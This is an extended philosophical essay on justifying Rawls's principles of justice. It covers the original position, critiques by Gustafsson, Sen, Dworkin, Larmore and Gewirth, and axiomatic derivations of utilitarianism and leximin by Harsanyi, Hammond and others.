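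Rawls has an answer to this case, as Gustafsson points out. He applies the difference principle to people's expectations, and the lowest expectation is 3 under A and 2 under B, so his version requires A. Gustafsson therefore constructs a case with a later opportunity to revise the choice. Choosing B at the start gives Alice and Bob 4 each. If the society chooses A, a chance event with even odds will put one of them on course for 9 and the other for 1. The society can then keep A, or it can switch to B, which at that stage gives each of them 3. The difference principle leads to trouble as follows:

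1. At the start, adopting A and keeping it gives each person an expected well-being of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. This is more than 4, so the society adopts A.
2. After the chance event, one person can expect only 1 under A. Switching would raise the lowest expectation to 3, so the society switches.
3. Both people end up with 3, although they could have had 4 by choosing B at the start.

If the society foresees the switch, it will choose B at the start and both people will get 4. That is still less than the 5 each could have expected if the society had adopted A and kept it. The difference principle is meant to raise the expectations of the least advantaged, but here following it lowers everyone's expectations.

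Gustafsson answers the possible objection that a society chooses its basic structure only once with a variant in which the chance event comes first and the society chooses afterwards. The difference principle again gives each person 3, whereas a rule of choosing A would have given an expected 5. The society could also commit to whichever plan was best at some starting point. But he finds no starting point that would be non-arbitrary for all its overlapping generations, and Rawls requires the parties to choose the same principles whenever someone takes up their point of view.

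In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) argue that Gustafsson's cases beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for one individual is also rational for a group. They also argue that the cases violate the fairness constraints of the original position, where claims of rationality are subordinate to claims of impartiality.

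It is not obvious that Gustafsson begs the question, since he appeals only to prospects that are better for everyone and never sets one person's gains against another's losses. But the two-stage case does contain a conflict after the chance event. Keeping A then leaves the unlucky person at 1, when he could have had 3, so that the lucky one can have 9. Both had reason to welcome this plan beforehand. Whether that reason still binds the loser is the kind of question Rawls raises with the strains of commitment, and a Rawlsian can fairly say that it needs a moral answer as well as a calculation.

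Gustafsson's argument also depends on which rivals are available. He says that finding a principle the parties would prefer is enough to show that they would reject the difference principle. His example is a principle that is identical except that it requires A in the simple case. No principle like that is on Rawls's list, which contains only reasonably simple conceptions. Average utility is on the list and handles all of these cases well, but it brings back the risk of a life on 2. So Gustafsson gives a strong reason to think that the difference principle could be improved, but he has not shown that the parties would choose any of the rivals Rawls listed over it.

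### Three children and a flute

Amartya Sen doubts that impartial choosers would settle on a single set of principles. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he describes three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne claims it because she is the only one who can play it, Bob because he is poor and has no other toys, and Carla because she spent months making it. None of them disputes the facts the others mention.

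Sen links each child's claim to a familiar theory. A utilitarian would probably favour Anne, who would get the most enjoyment from the flute, though Bob's poverty complicates the calculation. An egalitarian would favour Bob, and a libertarian would favour Carla. Each child would gain from his or her own argument, but a stranger with nothing at stake could also find any of the three convincing. Sen concludes that conflicting reasons of justice may all survive impartial scrutiny, and that Rawls was too confident that the original position would lead to a unique result.

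Rawls could object that the flute, like the food stall, is a misleading guide to the design of a society's main institutions. That is fair, but the same conflict arises over taxation, where people appeal to the productive use of money, to need, and to what the taxpayer has earned.

Rawls could also say that the parties are more than impartial strangers, since he specifies what they know and want. Suppose a party must choose a general rule for such cases without knowing which child he represents. If he uses maximin, he will probably favour giving things to the child who has least. If he maximises expected enjoyment, he may favour the child who can use them best. If he worries that nobody will make flutes when others can take them, he may let the makers keep them. He can no longer be biased towards one child, but he still has to decide which of these ways to reason is right.

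Sen thinks people can still make judgments about justice despite disagreements of this kind. They can often agree that one arrangement is worse than another without agreeing on a complete set of principles. For example, Anne, Bob and Carla could all agree that locking the flute in a cupboard would be worse than giving it to any one of them.

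## Deriving principles from moral ideals

Impartial people can reason in different ways, so a theorist who expects them to reach a particular result needs a ground for preferring one way of reasoning. The most likely ground is a moral ideal, such as equal respect for persons. But a theorist who already has such an ideal could perhaps argue from it directly, without the imaginary choice.

### What a hypothetical agreement can prove

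In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin grants for the sake of argument that the parties would choose Rawls's two principles. He then asks why their choice should matter to anyone else.

People who sign a contract have a reason to keep its terms, even if one of them misjudged his own interests, but a contract that nobody made gives no such reason. Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court cannot fairly force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

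Appeals to hypothetical agreement can still be persuasive. For example, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player seems right to reply that the other would have agreed to throw it in if the question had come up before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a vivid way of saying that throwing in the hand is fair and sensible. If the winning player could show that it was unfair, his hypothetical agreement would add nothing. Dworkin allows that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion because he would consent to it. But that consent shows what the man wants in the circumstances in which the doctor acts, whereas Rawls's parties choose in circumstances quite unlike those of the citizens who must live with the result.

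A defender of Rawls might say instead that the original position shows that the two principles are in everyone's interest. But what is in a person's interest depends on what he knows. Someone holding a ticket on a long shot might sell it before the race for twice what he paid, but it would be unfair to force him to sell at that price when the horse is about to win. In the earlier example of three classes, a citizen who knows that he would get 58 under average utility and 25 under the difference principle can likewise complain that it is unfair to hold him to a choice he would have made without knowing this.

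The defender will answer that people shouldn't use this kind of knowledge when they choose principles of justice. Dworkin replies that if principles that favour the talented are obviously unfair, we can reject them for that reason, and the parties are superfluous. If they are not obviously unfair, then the veil not only keeps out unfair proposals but also changes what it is rational for people to want, and the result no longer shows what is in the interest of actual people.

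The dilemma leaves out principles whose unfairness is hard to see. Anyone can see what is fair in the poker game, but the fairness of a tax system is much less obvious, and imagining a choice behind the veil may help people work it out. They would still need a reason to trust the veil as a test of fairness, and Dworkin goes on to look for one.

### A right that the parties do not choose

Rawls says that the conditions of the original position are ones we do in fact accept. Dworkin takes this to mean that the original position is a halfway point in a longer argument, which starts from a moral premise that Rawls never states in full. His case for what the premise must be has roughly four steps:

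1. A hypothetical agreement has no authority of its own, so the original position can support principles of justice only if some deeper moral premise justifies using it.
2. Every party to a contract has a veto. A veto makes sense as a test of justice only if individuals have some basic right that is not subordinate to a social goal or a duty.
3. This cannot be a right to a particular liberty or way of life. The parties don't know what they value, and the basic liberties are something they choose.
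4. Behind the veil, nobody can get better terms because of his class, talents or beliefs. A right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions would explain this.

The original position therefore rests on a right to equal concern and respect.

If the basic aim of politics were to maximise average welfare, we could test institutions by measuring average welfare, and it would be odd to let individuals protect their own interests by vetoing the best scheme. The parties to the contract might still choose average utility, as some critics believe they would, but only by coincidence or because of how the theorist had described their choice. In both cases the contract would add nothing to the goal. The same reasoning applies to a theory based on duties, such as a duty to obey God.

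Rawls's text fits this reading well. He says equal respect is owed to human beings as moral persons, and he never argues that the parties would choose equal respect as a means to something else. He even admits that his remarks on the basis of equality are not literally an argument.

The fourth step is weaker, since another ideal might explain the veil equally well. In a note to his 1985 article, Rawls called Dworkin's suggestion ingenious but declined to follow it. He preferred to say that his theory starts from ideal conceptions of citizens as free and equal and of society as fair cooperation, and that rights, duties and goals are only elements of these conceptions. He and Dworkin disagree about which ideal comes first, but Dworkin's main point still holds, because the parties don't choose Rawls's ideal conceptions either.

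If that point is right, the two principles get whatever authority they have from the ideal, and the parties' choice only shows what the ideal requires. Someone who cares more about the victory of a class or a religion than about equal respect has no reason to care what the parties would choose. In theory, a person who accepts equal respect could derive the two principles from it without imagining any parties.

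The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* answers the charge that the agreement contributes nothing to the justification of the principles by comparing it to a rule of inference. It argues that it would be peculiar to say that only the axioms of a proof, and not the rules of inference, give reasons for a theorem. The comparison is useful, but it implies that the agreement adds no authority of its own, since a rule of inference only carries support from the premises to the conclusion. It also somewhat overrates the reliability of the original position. Logicians can show that a valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but nobody has shown anything similar about choices behind a veil of ignorance.

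### Two ways of treating moral convictions

Dworkin does not claim that the right to equal concern and respect is self-evident. He distinguishes two models of moral reasoning. On the natural model, our convictions are observations of an independent moral reality, like an astronomer's data. On the constructive model, people must build a consistent public programme of action from their convictions, as a judge builds a principle from precedents.

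The natural and constructive models can lead to different decisions. Suppose an official believes that attempted murder deserves a lighter sentence than murder, but also that guilt depends only on what a person intended, and he cannot find a principle that reconciles the two beliefs. On the natural model, he may keep both and trust that a reconciling principle exists, as an astronomer keeps an observation that he can't yet explain. On the constructive model, he must give one of them up, at least for now, because he may not exercise power over people on grounds that he cannot set out consistently in public.

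This affects how much we can conclude when a theory is chosen over a short list of rivals. Suppose the list contains classical utilitarianism and the two principles but omits average utility. People might reject the classical theory because they see no value in pleasure apart from the beings who feel it, and so choose the two principles. They might have preferred average utility to both if it had been on the list. Yet average utility agrees with classical utilitarianism on more particular decisions than it does with the two principles. If average utility were the true theory, the rejected theory would be closer to the truth than the chosen one. This is a strong reply to Rawls's suggestion that a finally adequate theory would look more like his own than like its rivals.

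On the constructive model, none of this is a problem, because officials need only the best public theory they can now defend. Dworkin thinks Rawls's method belongs to this model, and his reading gives some support to the sufficiency claim. But that support depends on another moral premise that the parties do not choose, namely that it is unfair for officials to use power except on the basis of a consistent public theory.

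### Respect as the reason for seeking agreement

The political philosopher Charles Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, reaches a similar conclusion about Rawls's later work. Rawls holds there that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse. Larmore accepts this principle and asks why citizens' endorsement should matter.

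His answer begins with the fact that the state enforces its principles. Suppose it threatens to fine a shopkeeper for opening on a holy day that means nothing to her. The threat appeals to her reason in one sense, since she has a reason to avoid the fine. But the people who made the rule have not asked whether she could see any reason to accept the rule itself, although they would insist on such a reason before accepting a rule themselves. They treat her merely as a means to compliance. Force is not wrong in itself, or there could be no states, but respect for persons requires that enforced principles be as justifiable to the people they bind as to the people who propose them.

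Respect cannot get its authority from the agreement of reasonable citizens. If someone said that respect matters because they all accept it, we could ask why their acceptance matters, and the answer would be that we owe them respect. Larmore says that respect is "what impels us to look for common ground at all". Respect also determines which agreement counts, namely agreement among reasonable people already committed to respecting one another as equals. Citizens who want to live by principles they can all accept must therefore acknowledge at least one moral requirement that does not depend on their collective will.

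Rawls sometimes says that the parties in the original position would choose the principle of legitimacy along with his two principles of justice, as if it had the same standing. But elsewhere he says that the conditions of the original position embody values that the parties do not choose. Larmore thinks the second remark is right and that Rawls should have stated its consequences openly.

A value can be unchosen without being self-evident. Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, says that the idea of equal human dignity grew out of particular religious and cultural traditions, and that people may have needed a particular history to appreciate it. The idea can still apply to everyone. Its history gives those who believe in it no reason to abandon it, though someone from another tradition may still reject it.

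### Gewirth's derivation from action

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, wanted an argument that nobody could escape by rejecting an ideal. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he starts from the bare fact that people act for purposes. This is a premise about agency and not a moral ideal, and a burglar has to accept it as much as a saint. The argument is about what an agent must accept if he is to be consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out in steps that come to roughly this:

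1. I act for some purpose.
2. My purpose is good, in the minimal sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, since without them I have little or no chance of achieving any purpose.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
7. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

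Freedom here means that a person can control what he does by his own informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels: what he needs to act at all, such as life, health and food; what he needs to keep his existing abilities, such as not being robbed or deceived; and what he needs to extend them, such as education and income.

Up to the sixth step, the agent is only protecting his own interests. The last step makes the claim moral. The agent's only basis for claiming the rights is that he has purposes to pursue, which is also true of every other agent. A burglar who claims these rights for himself but denies them to the householder contradicts himself. Gewirth concludes that everyone must respect the freedom and well-being of the people affected by his actions as well as his own. This includes helping those who cannot secure these goods for themselves, when the helper can do so without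 a comparable loss.

The most doubtful step is the one from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "other people ought not to interfere". Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a teaching handout, presents the proof as a reduction to absurdity. If the burglar denies that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone, he must think that they may interfere, which makes it permissible for him to lack freedom and well-being. This contradicts his earlier acceptance that he must have them.

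The two claims conflict only if "must" and "may" belong to the same set of standards. A chess player can think that she must protect her king in order to win and also that her opponent may attack it under the rules. Gewirth's defenders can reply that chess is optional, whereas nobody can pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being. That makes the need greater, but it is still the agent's own need. If two shipwrecked sailors each need the only life jacket to survive, each can try to get it without having to believe that the other does wrong by trying too.

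Gewirth insisted that the agent's "must" is more than a detached statement about means and ends, because an agent cannot be indifferent to whether he is able to act. The sailors aren't indifferent either, but a sailor who desperately wants the jacket, tells himself to get it and shouts at the other man to let go still hasn't given that man a reason to do so.

Appealing to the similarity between agents doesn't close this gap. If the burglar accepts only that he needs freedom and will defend it, consistency requires him to accept the same about the householder. Each then knows why the other is fighting, but neither owes the other anything. The last step leads to equal rights only if the burglar has already made a claim that other people ought to respect, and he can avoid making one.

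Gewirth's supporters think he can't. Beyleveld holds that, as a matter of pure logic, an agent must think others categorically ought to respect the conditions of his agency, unless he is willing to give them up. In an earlier book, Beyleveld (1991) classified the criticisms of Gewirth and blamed most of the resistance on misunderstanding of the method. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defended the argument by saying that prudence requires a person to identify with the role of an agent in general. Someone who thinks of himself that way would find it hard to favour his own freedom over the householder's. But the burglar can ask why prudence should require this of him, and the requirement looks much closer to an ideal of impartiality than to the bare fact that he acts for purposes.

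Gewirth's argument would be much stronger if it added the premise that people owe each other reasons both sides can accept, which is very close to Larmore's principle of respect. Gewirth would then have a plausible derivation from an ideal premise, but he would lose the advantage of starting from something that even a burglar has to accept.

Gewirth later argued that equal rights to freedom and well-being support a state that does far more than prevent violence, including some form of economic democracy. But a right to well-being does not by itself determine how much income the poorest class should have. In the three-class example, the difference principle gives that class 14 and the mixed conception gives it 10, enough to cover the essential needs of a decent life. Both schemes leave everyone able to act and pursue their purposes, so someone who accepts these rights needs a further argument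 to choose between them.

### Rawls against self-evidence and definition

At the end of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes two common ways of justifying an ethical theory and rejects both. The first, which he calls Cartesian, starts from principles that people can supposedly see to be true, perhaps necessarily true, and deduces more specific standards from them. The second defines moral terms in non-moral ones. Rawls calls this naturalism, though he admits that he is abusing the word. For example, if "just" meant "producing the most satisfaction", social scientists could find out which institutions are just.

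Rawls doubts that any first principles, or any conditions on choosing them, are necessary or define morality. He considers his own principles contingent because the parties choose them in light of general facts about people and societies. (G. A. Cohen later argued that a principle which depends on facts must rest on a deeper one that does not.) Rawls also argues that definitions only move the problem of justification. A utilitarian who defines justice as maximum satisfaction has put his whole doctrine into the definition, which he then has to justify.

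Rawls adds that "mere proof is not justification". A proof shows how propositions are logically related, and it justifies its conclusion only to people who already accept its starting points or who come to accept them because the conclusions are so convincing. This standard is reasonable and also applies to proofs from formal axioms.

These objections don't apply to Dworkin or Larmore, neither of whom relies on self-evidence or on definitions. They don't quite fit Gewirth either, whose book came later. He called his theory a modified naturalism, but he doesn't define rights in non-moral terms. Rawls's late restatement contains a better reply to Gewirth. In it, Rawls distinguishes being rational, which means pursuing one's ends intelligently, from being reasonable, which involves being willing to propose fair terms and keep to them. He denies that principles of justice can be derived from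 rationality alone. Gewirth's burglar can be perfectly rational and have no interest in fair terms, so Rawls would expect the gap in Gewirth's derivation.

### Whether respect is definite enough to start from

Rawls separately objects to deriving principles from respect for persons or human dignity. He doesn't deny that these ideas matter, but he says that "it is precisely these ideas that call for interpretation", and that we cannot start from them because they have no definite content until we have principles of justice. Once we have the principles, we can say what respect requires, such as not taking away some people's freedom to give others greater welfare.

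Dworkin himself supplies good evidence for this objection. He describes four people who all accept the right to equal concern and respect. One thinks it requires equal opportunity to compete for positions on merit. Another thinks it requires complete equality of income and status. A third thinks it requires the highest average welfare, with each person's welfare counted on the same scale. The fourth thinks it requires Rawls's priority of liberty and the inequalities his principles allow. In the three-class example, where fair opportunity is already secure, the first could accept any of the three schemes and the second would reject them all. The third would choose average utility and the fourth the difference principle.

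Larmore also makes a partial concession in a note. He says that respect means a great many things, and he agrees with Rawls that liberal principles, such as the principle of legitimacy, are the best guide to the relevant sense. He adds that we should then look for the sense of respect on which those principles rest. This is coherent, just as a doctor may identify a disease by its symptoms and still think that the disease causes them. But if people identify the right kind of respect partly by looking at liberal principles, they cannot also use it as independent proof of those principles.

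In the late restatement, Rawls makes the same point about his own favoured ideal. He asks whether several principles might take seriously the idea of citizens as free and equal. If several do, people will hold principles with very different requirements and argue endlessly, influenced by which principle favours them most. He proposes that the most appropriate principles are those that citizens would select when fairly represented as free and equal. He carries out this proposal through the argument from the original position.

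Dworkin's third person seems to accept the ideal of equal respect and reject the difference principle without contradicting himself. Deriving that principle from the ideal therefore requires further premises about how to interpret the ideal, and the original position is one way to supply them. The veil stops people from interpreting equal respect to suit their own class. The list gives them rival interpretations to compare, and the requirement that principles be public and stable may rule some out.

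This answers one part of Dworkin's criticism. The selection does more than display what the ideal already contained, because the ideal alone did not determine the result. Dworkin could accept this, since he ends by describing the original position as a device for testing rival accounts of what equal concern and respect require. Rawls has no similar answer about authority. He needs the ideal of free and equal citizens before the parties can choose anything, and he relies on it to explain why their choice matters. He and Dworkin agree on that point, though they describe the ideal differently.

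Testing interpretations still may not require self-interested parties behind a veil. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that we ask directly which rules nobody could reasonably reject, given that everyone wants rules they can justify to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that rational bargaining behind a veil distracts from this question. Rawls replies that people who knew all about themselves could agree only on a few obvious cases. The original position makes the question more precise, but it does so through assumptions that need defending. For example, the earlier choice between the difference principle and the mixed conception depended on what people need to live as free and equal citizens, so Rawls has to interpret the ideal again to settle it.

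A theorist could avoid some of this by starting from a more definite ideal. Rawls considers giving the parties a principle of reciprocity, under which the better-off may gain only in ways that also benefit the worse-off. In the three-class example, this would rule out both of the difference principle's rivals, because each gives the richest class more at the expense of the poorest. He sees no reason to assume this version would be less convincing than his own, and he thinks it deserves further study. But he warns against building in principles that are themselves in dispute. He says it would be fruitless to defeat average utility by forbidding the parties to take chances, since utilitarians think taking chances is legitimate. Utilitarians could also object to a premise of reciprocity on the grounds that it assumes what they dispute.

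## Deriving principles from axioms

Economists have tried to start from weaker premises than reciprocity. They take several axioms that each look modest and prove that only one way of ranking societies satisfies all of them. Such proofs exist for utilitarianism and for a close relative of the difference principle.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi gave two formal arguments for utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace the first to a 1953 paper, which sketches the argument from equal chances in a few lines. They trace the second to a 1955 paper, which adds what economists now call the aggregation theorem, which does not require a veil of ignorance.

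Both arguments use John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice between lotteries, meaning prospects whose outcomes have known probabilities. Its axioms require a person to rank all lotteries consistently and not to treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. They also include strong independence, which requires someone who prefers A to B to prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that he always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

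The aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The social ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, apart from a constant. If we also assume symmetry between people, the weights are equal.

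An example shows why the theorem rules out a separate concern with equality. Suppose a coin toss will give Ruth a utility of 10 and Tom 0, or the reverse, while another policy gives each of them 5 for certain. Both people expect 5 either way, so they are indifferent, and by the third premise society must be too. By the second premise, the social value of the coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. So W(5, 5) = ½W(10, 0) + ½W(0, 10). An egalitarian would want to rank (5, 5) above both unequal outcomes, but an average can't be higher than both of the values being averaged.

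The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ruth and Tom both need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other. Strong independence then implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than handing it to Ruth. Diamond thought that a social ranking might reasonably depend on the fairness of the procedure. Harsanyi replied that people who act for society should be at least as rational as they are in their private affairs. That seems right, but Sen points out in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that the dispute is about whether strong independence is the more rational standard here.

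Sen also has an objection that applies even if all the premises are true. He imagines someone who thinks that one policy would give two people welfare levels of 0 and 10, and that another would give them 2 and 5. This person prefers the second policy despite its lower total, and their choices between lotteries may still satisfy the axioms. The utilities that the theorem adds up could then be 0 and 10 for the first policy and 4 and 7 for the second, so that the second has the higher total, 11 to 10. The figures of 4 and 7 already include the person's concern for whoever is worse off. The person maximises a sum, as the theorem requires, without being a utilitarian about welfare. Sen says that nobody can settle the moral question by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition".

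### What the impartial observer argument proves

The argument from equal chances has more premises than its usual short version suggests. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, sets them out in full. Let (x, j) stand for living in society x in person j's position, with j's tastes as well as j's income. Let Lₓ be the lottery that gives an observer a 1/n chance of each of the positions (x, 1), …, (x, n). The premises are:

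1. Each observer's preferences over such lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. Equal chance: an observer judges x morally at least as good as y exactly when he finds Lₓ at least as good as Lᵧ.
3. Consideration of others: an observer finds (x, j) at least as good as (y, j) exactly when j finds x at least as good as y.
4. Uniformity: all observers have the same preferences over these lotteries.

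The conclusion is that all observers rank societies by average utility, w(x) = (1/n)u₁(x) + … + (1/n)uₙ(x), where each uⱼ represents j's own preferences.

Harsanyi's exposition may suggest that the first three premises are enough. He thought uniformity would follow from a complete knowledge of psychology, because observers who knew what causes people's preferences would all assign the same utilities to a given position. Mongin answers with a variation on a fable by La Fontaine, in which a rich, worried banker would prefer to be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would prefer to be rich and worried like the banker. They may both understand perfectly how satisfied each man is with his life and still disagree about whose life they would prefer to have.

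Without uniformity, each observer i has his own formula, wᵢ(x) = (1/n)uᵢ₁(x) + … + (1/n)uᵢₙ(x). Suppose a tax cut would help the banker and harm the shoemaker. One observer puts the gain at 6 and the loss at 4, and approves of the cut. Another puts the gain at 3 and the loss at 5, and disapproves. They disagree even though both respect what each man wants for himself and assume an equal chance of being either man.

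The equal chance premise is also a stronger assumption than it looks. If it describes what an ignorant person should believe, it relies on the rule that unknown possibilities should be treated as equally likely, which Rawls rejected. Mongin suggests that observers might instead have different subjective probabilities of being each person, in which case their formulas would give people unequal weights. If the premise expresses the moral idea that everyone deserves equal treatment, it is much more plausible, but then the theorist has assumed the equal weights instead of proving them.

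Mongin concludes that the argument cannot "bridge the whole gap from impartiality to utilitarianism". He thinks it still proves that an observer who accepts the weaker premises must rank societies by some weighted sum of utilities, although the weights and the way of comparing different people's utilities may vary from one observer to another.

A different treatment of ignorance leads to a compromise between Harsanyi and Rawls. *The ignorant observer* replaces an equal chance of being each person with the set of all possible probability distributions over individuals. Under the paper's most restrictive conditions, the observer ranks societies by a weighted average of mean utility and the utility of the worst-off person. For example, two people might have utilities of 1 and 10 in one society and 2 and 5 in another. The first society has the higher mean (5.5 against 3.5), and the second has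 the higher minimum (2 against 1). An observer who gives the minimum more than two thirds of the weight prefers the second society, and one who gives it less prefers the first. The paper concludes that impartiality does not settle the choice between Harsanyi's position and Rawls's.

### One case and two sets of axioms

Leximin is the rule of comparing the worst-off people in two societies, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are tied, and so on upwards. It improves on plain maximin, which treats (2, 5) and (2, 9) as equally good although one person is better off in the second and nobody is worse off. In the mid-1970s several economists and philosophers, including Peter Hammond, found axioms that only leximin satisfies. One version uses these four:

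- Anonymity: exchanging two people's levels of well-being makes no difference, so (1, 10) and (10, 1) are equally good.
- Pareto: a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.
- Independence: the ranking of two societies depends only on how well off people are in those two.
- Hammond equity: suppose one person is worse off than another in both of two societies, the two people prefer different societies, and everyone else is equally well off in both. Then the society that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good.

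The independence axiom is different from strong independence, and it excludes one form of list-dependence by assumption. The chooser who minimised regret in the earlier example violates the axiom, because adding a third scheme reversed his ranking of the other two.

The first person is worse off than the second in both (1, 10) and (2, 5) and prefers (2, 5), so Hammond equity makes (2, 5) at least as good as (1, 10). To show that it is strictly better, consider a third society, (1.5, 4). Hammond equity makes (1.5, 4) at least as good as (1, 10), and Pareto makes (2, 5) better than (1.5, 4). So (2, 5) is better than (1, 10). The reasoning would be the same if the second person had a million instead of 10.

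The sum favours (1, 10), by 11 to 7. Its characterisation keeps anonymity, Pareto and independence but drops Hammond equity. In its place is an assumption about which comparisons of well-being are meaningful: we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses but not their levels. It is as if each person had a thermometer with the same size of degree but an unknown zero point. The ranking of societies must then stay the same if we add a constant to one person's figures, or subtract one, in every society. The proof for this case is short:

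1. Compare (1, 10) with (6, 5). Subtract 1 from the first person's figures and 5 from the second person's. This gives (0, 5) and (5, 0).
2. By anonymity, (0, 5) and (5, 0) are equally good, so (1, 10) and (6, 5) are equally good too.
3. By Pareto, (6, 5) is better than (2, 5). So (1, 10) is better than (2, 5).

Hammond equity is meaningless on this assumption because it requires us to know who is worse off. Adding 10 to the first person's figures turns the original pair into (11, 10) and (12, 5), which makes him the better-off person in both.

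If we could compare levels but not gains, the sum would be the meaningless rule, not leximin. Any rescaling that kept the levels in order would then be equally good. For example, we could replace 1, 2, 5 and 10 with 1, 8, 9 and 10, which would change the two societies from (1, 10) and (2, 5) to (1, 10) and (8, 9). The sum would then favour the second society instead of the first, while leximin would favour the second both before and after the change.

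Sen concludes from this that nobody can complain that leximin ignores the size of gains and losses if only levels are comparable. If gains are comparable too, the complaint is serious, and we have to decide whether the first person's gain of 1 matters more than the second person's loss of 5. Most people seem to think they can compare both, at least roughly. Some proofs of utilitarianism allow both comparisons, but they need other axioms instead. One of these, which leximin violates, is that a tiny change in well-being never overturns a clear preference.

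Hammond equity also becomes more demanding as the population grows. If three people are at (1, 10, 10), applying the axiom to the first two makes (1.5, 5, 10) at least as good, and applying it to the first and third makes (2, 5, 5) at least as good as that. Each step changes the levels of only two people, but repeated steps allow a gain of 1 for one person to outweigh a loss of 5 for each of any number of others. For Sen, the least acceptable part of leximin is this move from two people to many.

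Both sets of axioms exclude average utility with a floor. One version of it first minimises the total shortfall below 10 and then maximises total utility. This rule satisfies anonymity, Pareto and independence. But with only the poorest and middle classes from the three-class example, it ranks (10, 24) above (14, 18), which Hammond equity forbids. The rule also depends on whether a person's level is below 10, a question the utilitarian assumption makes meaningless. Someone who finds a floor plausible therefore has a reason to doubt both sets of axioms.

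These theorems concern rankings of societies by people's well-being alone. d'Aspremont (1985) says in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* that the main justification for this restriction is practical. The restriction matters a good deal for Rawls because he measures people's positions by primary goods and gives the basic liberties priority over income. The characterisation of leximin therefore supports at most the difference principle, which is one part of his conception, and only if an index of primary goods can replace well-being.

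### Strasnick's derivation and Wolff's criticism

In 1976 the philosopher Strasnick, who had written his Harvard doctoral thesis under Rawls and others, published a proof meant to connect such axioms with the original position. In a case like (1, 10) against (2, 5), two people's preferences conflict, and a social planner has to decide whose takes priority. Strasnick argued that the idea of an original position constrains how the planner may assign priorities. Together with some plausible principles of social choice, this constraint leads to a ranking that agrees with the difference principle.

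Robert Paul Wolff, who wrote an early book on Rawls, published a refutation in December of the same year. Wolff (2016) recalls its main point in *A Letter from John Rawls*. Strasnick had borrowed his framework from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who assumes ordinal preferences, which rank options without measuring the distances between them. But Wolff thinks Rawls implicitly relies on cardinal utilities, which do measure those distances. He argues that Strasnick's premises, read correctly, are tautologies that entail nothing significant.

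Rawls denied that he needed cardinal utilities. He says that to apply the difference principle, we only have to find the lowest position and judge what would improve it. Wolff replies that an index of primary goods makes no sense without cardinal utility. But the difference principle only needs the index to rank positions, though combining income, opportunities and self-respect into one index is still hard. The leximin proof supports Rawls, since it never uses the size of a gain. It does compare one person's level with another's, which Arrow's original framework doesn't allow, and without such comparisons nobody can say who is worst off. Wolff may be right about Strasnick's premises, but his criticism doesn't undermine the later theorems that explicitly assume these comparisons are possible.

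Rawls had hoped for a moral geometry, but he was unenthusiastic about the proofs of his own principle. In a 1977 letter to Wolff, he said he thought Strasnick's theorems were correct, though badly presented, and that four or five similar proofs were in circulation. He added, "It's hard to know what their real significance is."

### Which rules the original position can support

A more general approach is to ask which rules any self-interested chooser behind a veil could support. De Coninck and Van De Putte (2025), in *Original position arguments*, assume that the chooser doesn't know who he is or which of several possible states of the world is the real one. They combine both kinds of ignorance into a single set of possibilities. An original position argument supports a social rule if some rule of individual choice, applied to this combined set, always selects the same options as the social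 rule. The individual rule must consider only the chooser's own payoffs, ignore how we label the possibilities and options, and give the same answer if we copy every possibility the same number of times.

On this definition, the argument from maximin to the difference principle and Harsanyi's argument from equal chances are both valid. De Coninck and Van De Putte prove that an original position argument can support a social rule if and only if the rule satisfies two axioms:

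- Within a state of the world, it makes no difference which person gets which payoff.
- For any one person, it makes no difference which payoff he gets in which state.

Both axioms concern exchanges of payoffs that we make in the same way for every option. They are very strong, though they sound harmless. In the following example, a society must choose a scheme without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry.

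| Scheme | Wet year: Ruth | Wet year: Tom | Dry year: Ruth | Dry year: Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A rule that satisfies both axioms must treat schemes A, B and C alike, even though A seems the worst because Ruth gets nothing whatever happens. Exchanging Ruth's and Tom's payoffs in the dry year turns A into B and B into A, so the first axiom requires the rule to treat A and B alike. Exchanging Tom's payoffs between the two years turns B into C and C into B, so the second axiom requires the same for B and C. A chooser behind the veil cannot tell the three schemes apart either, because each offers him 0 in two of the four possibilities and 10 in the other two.

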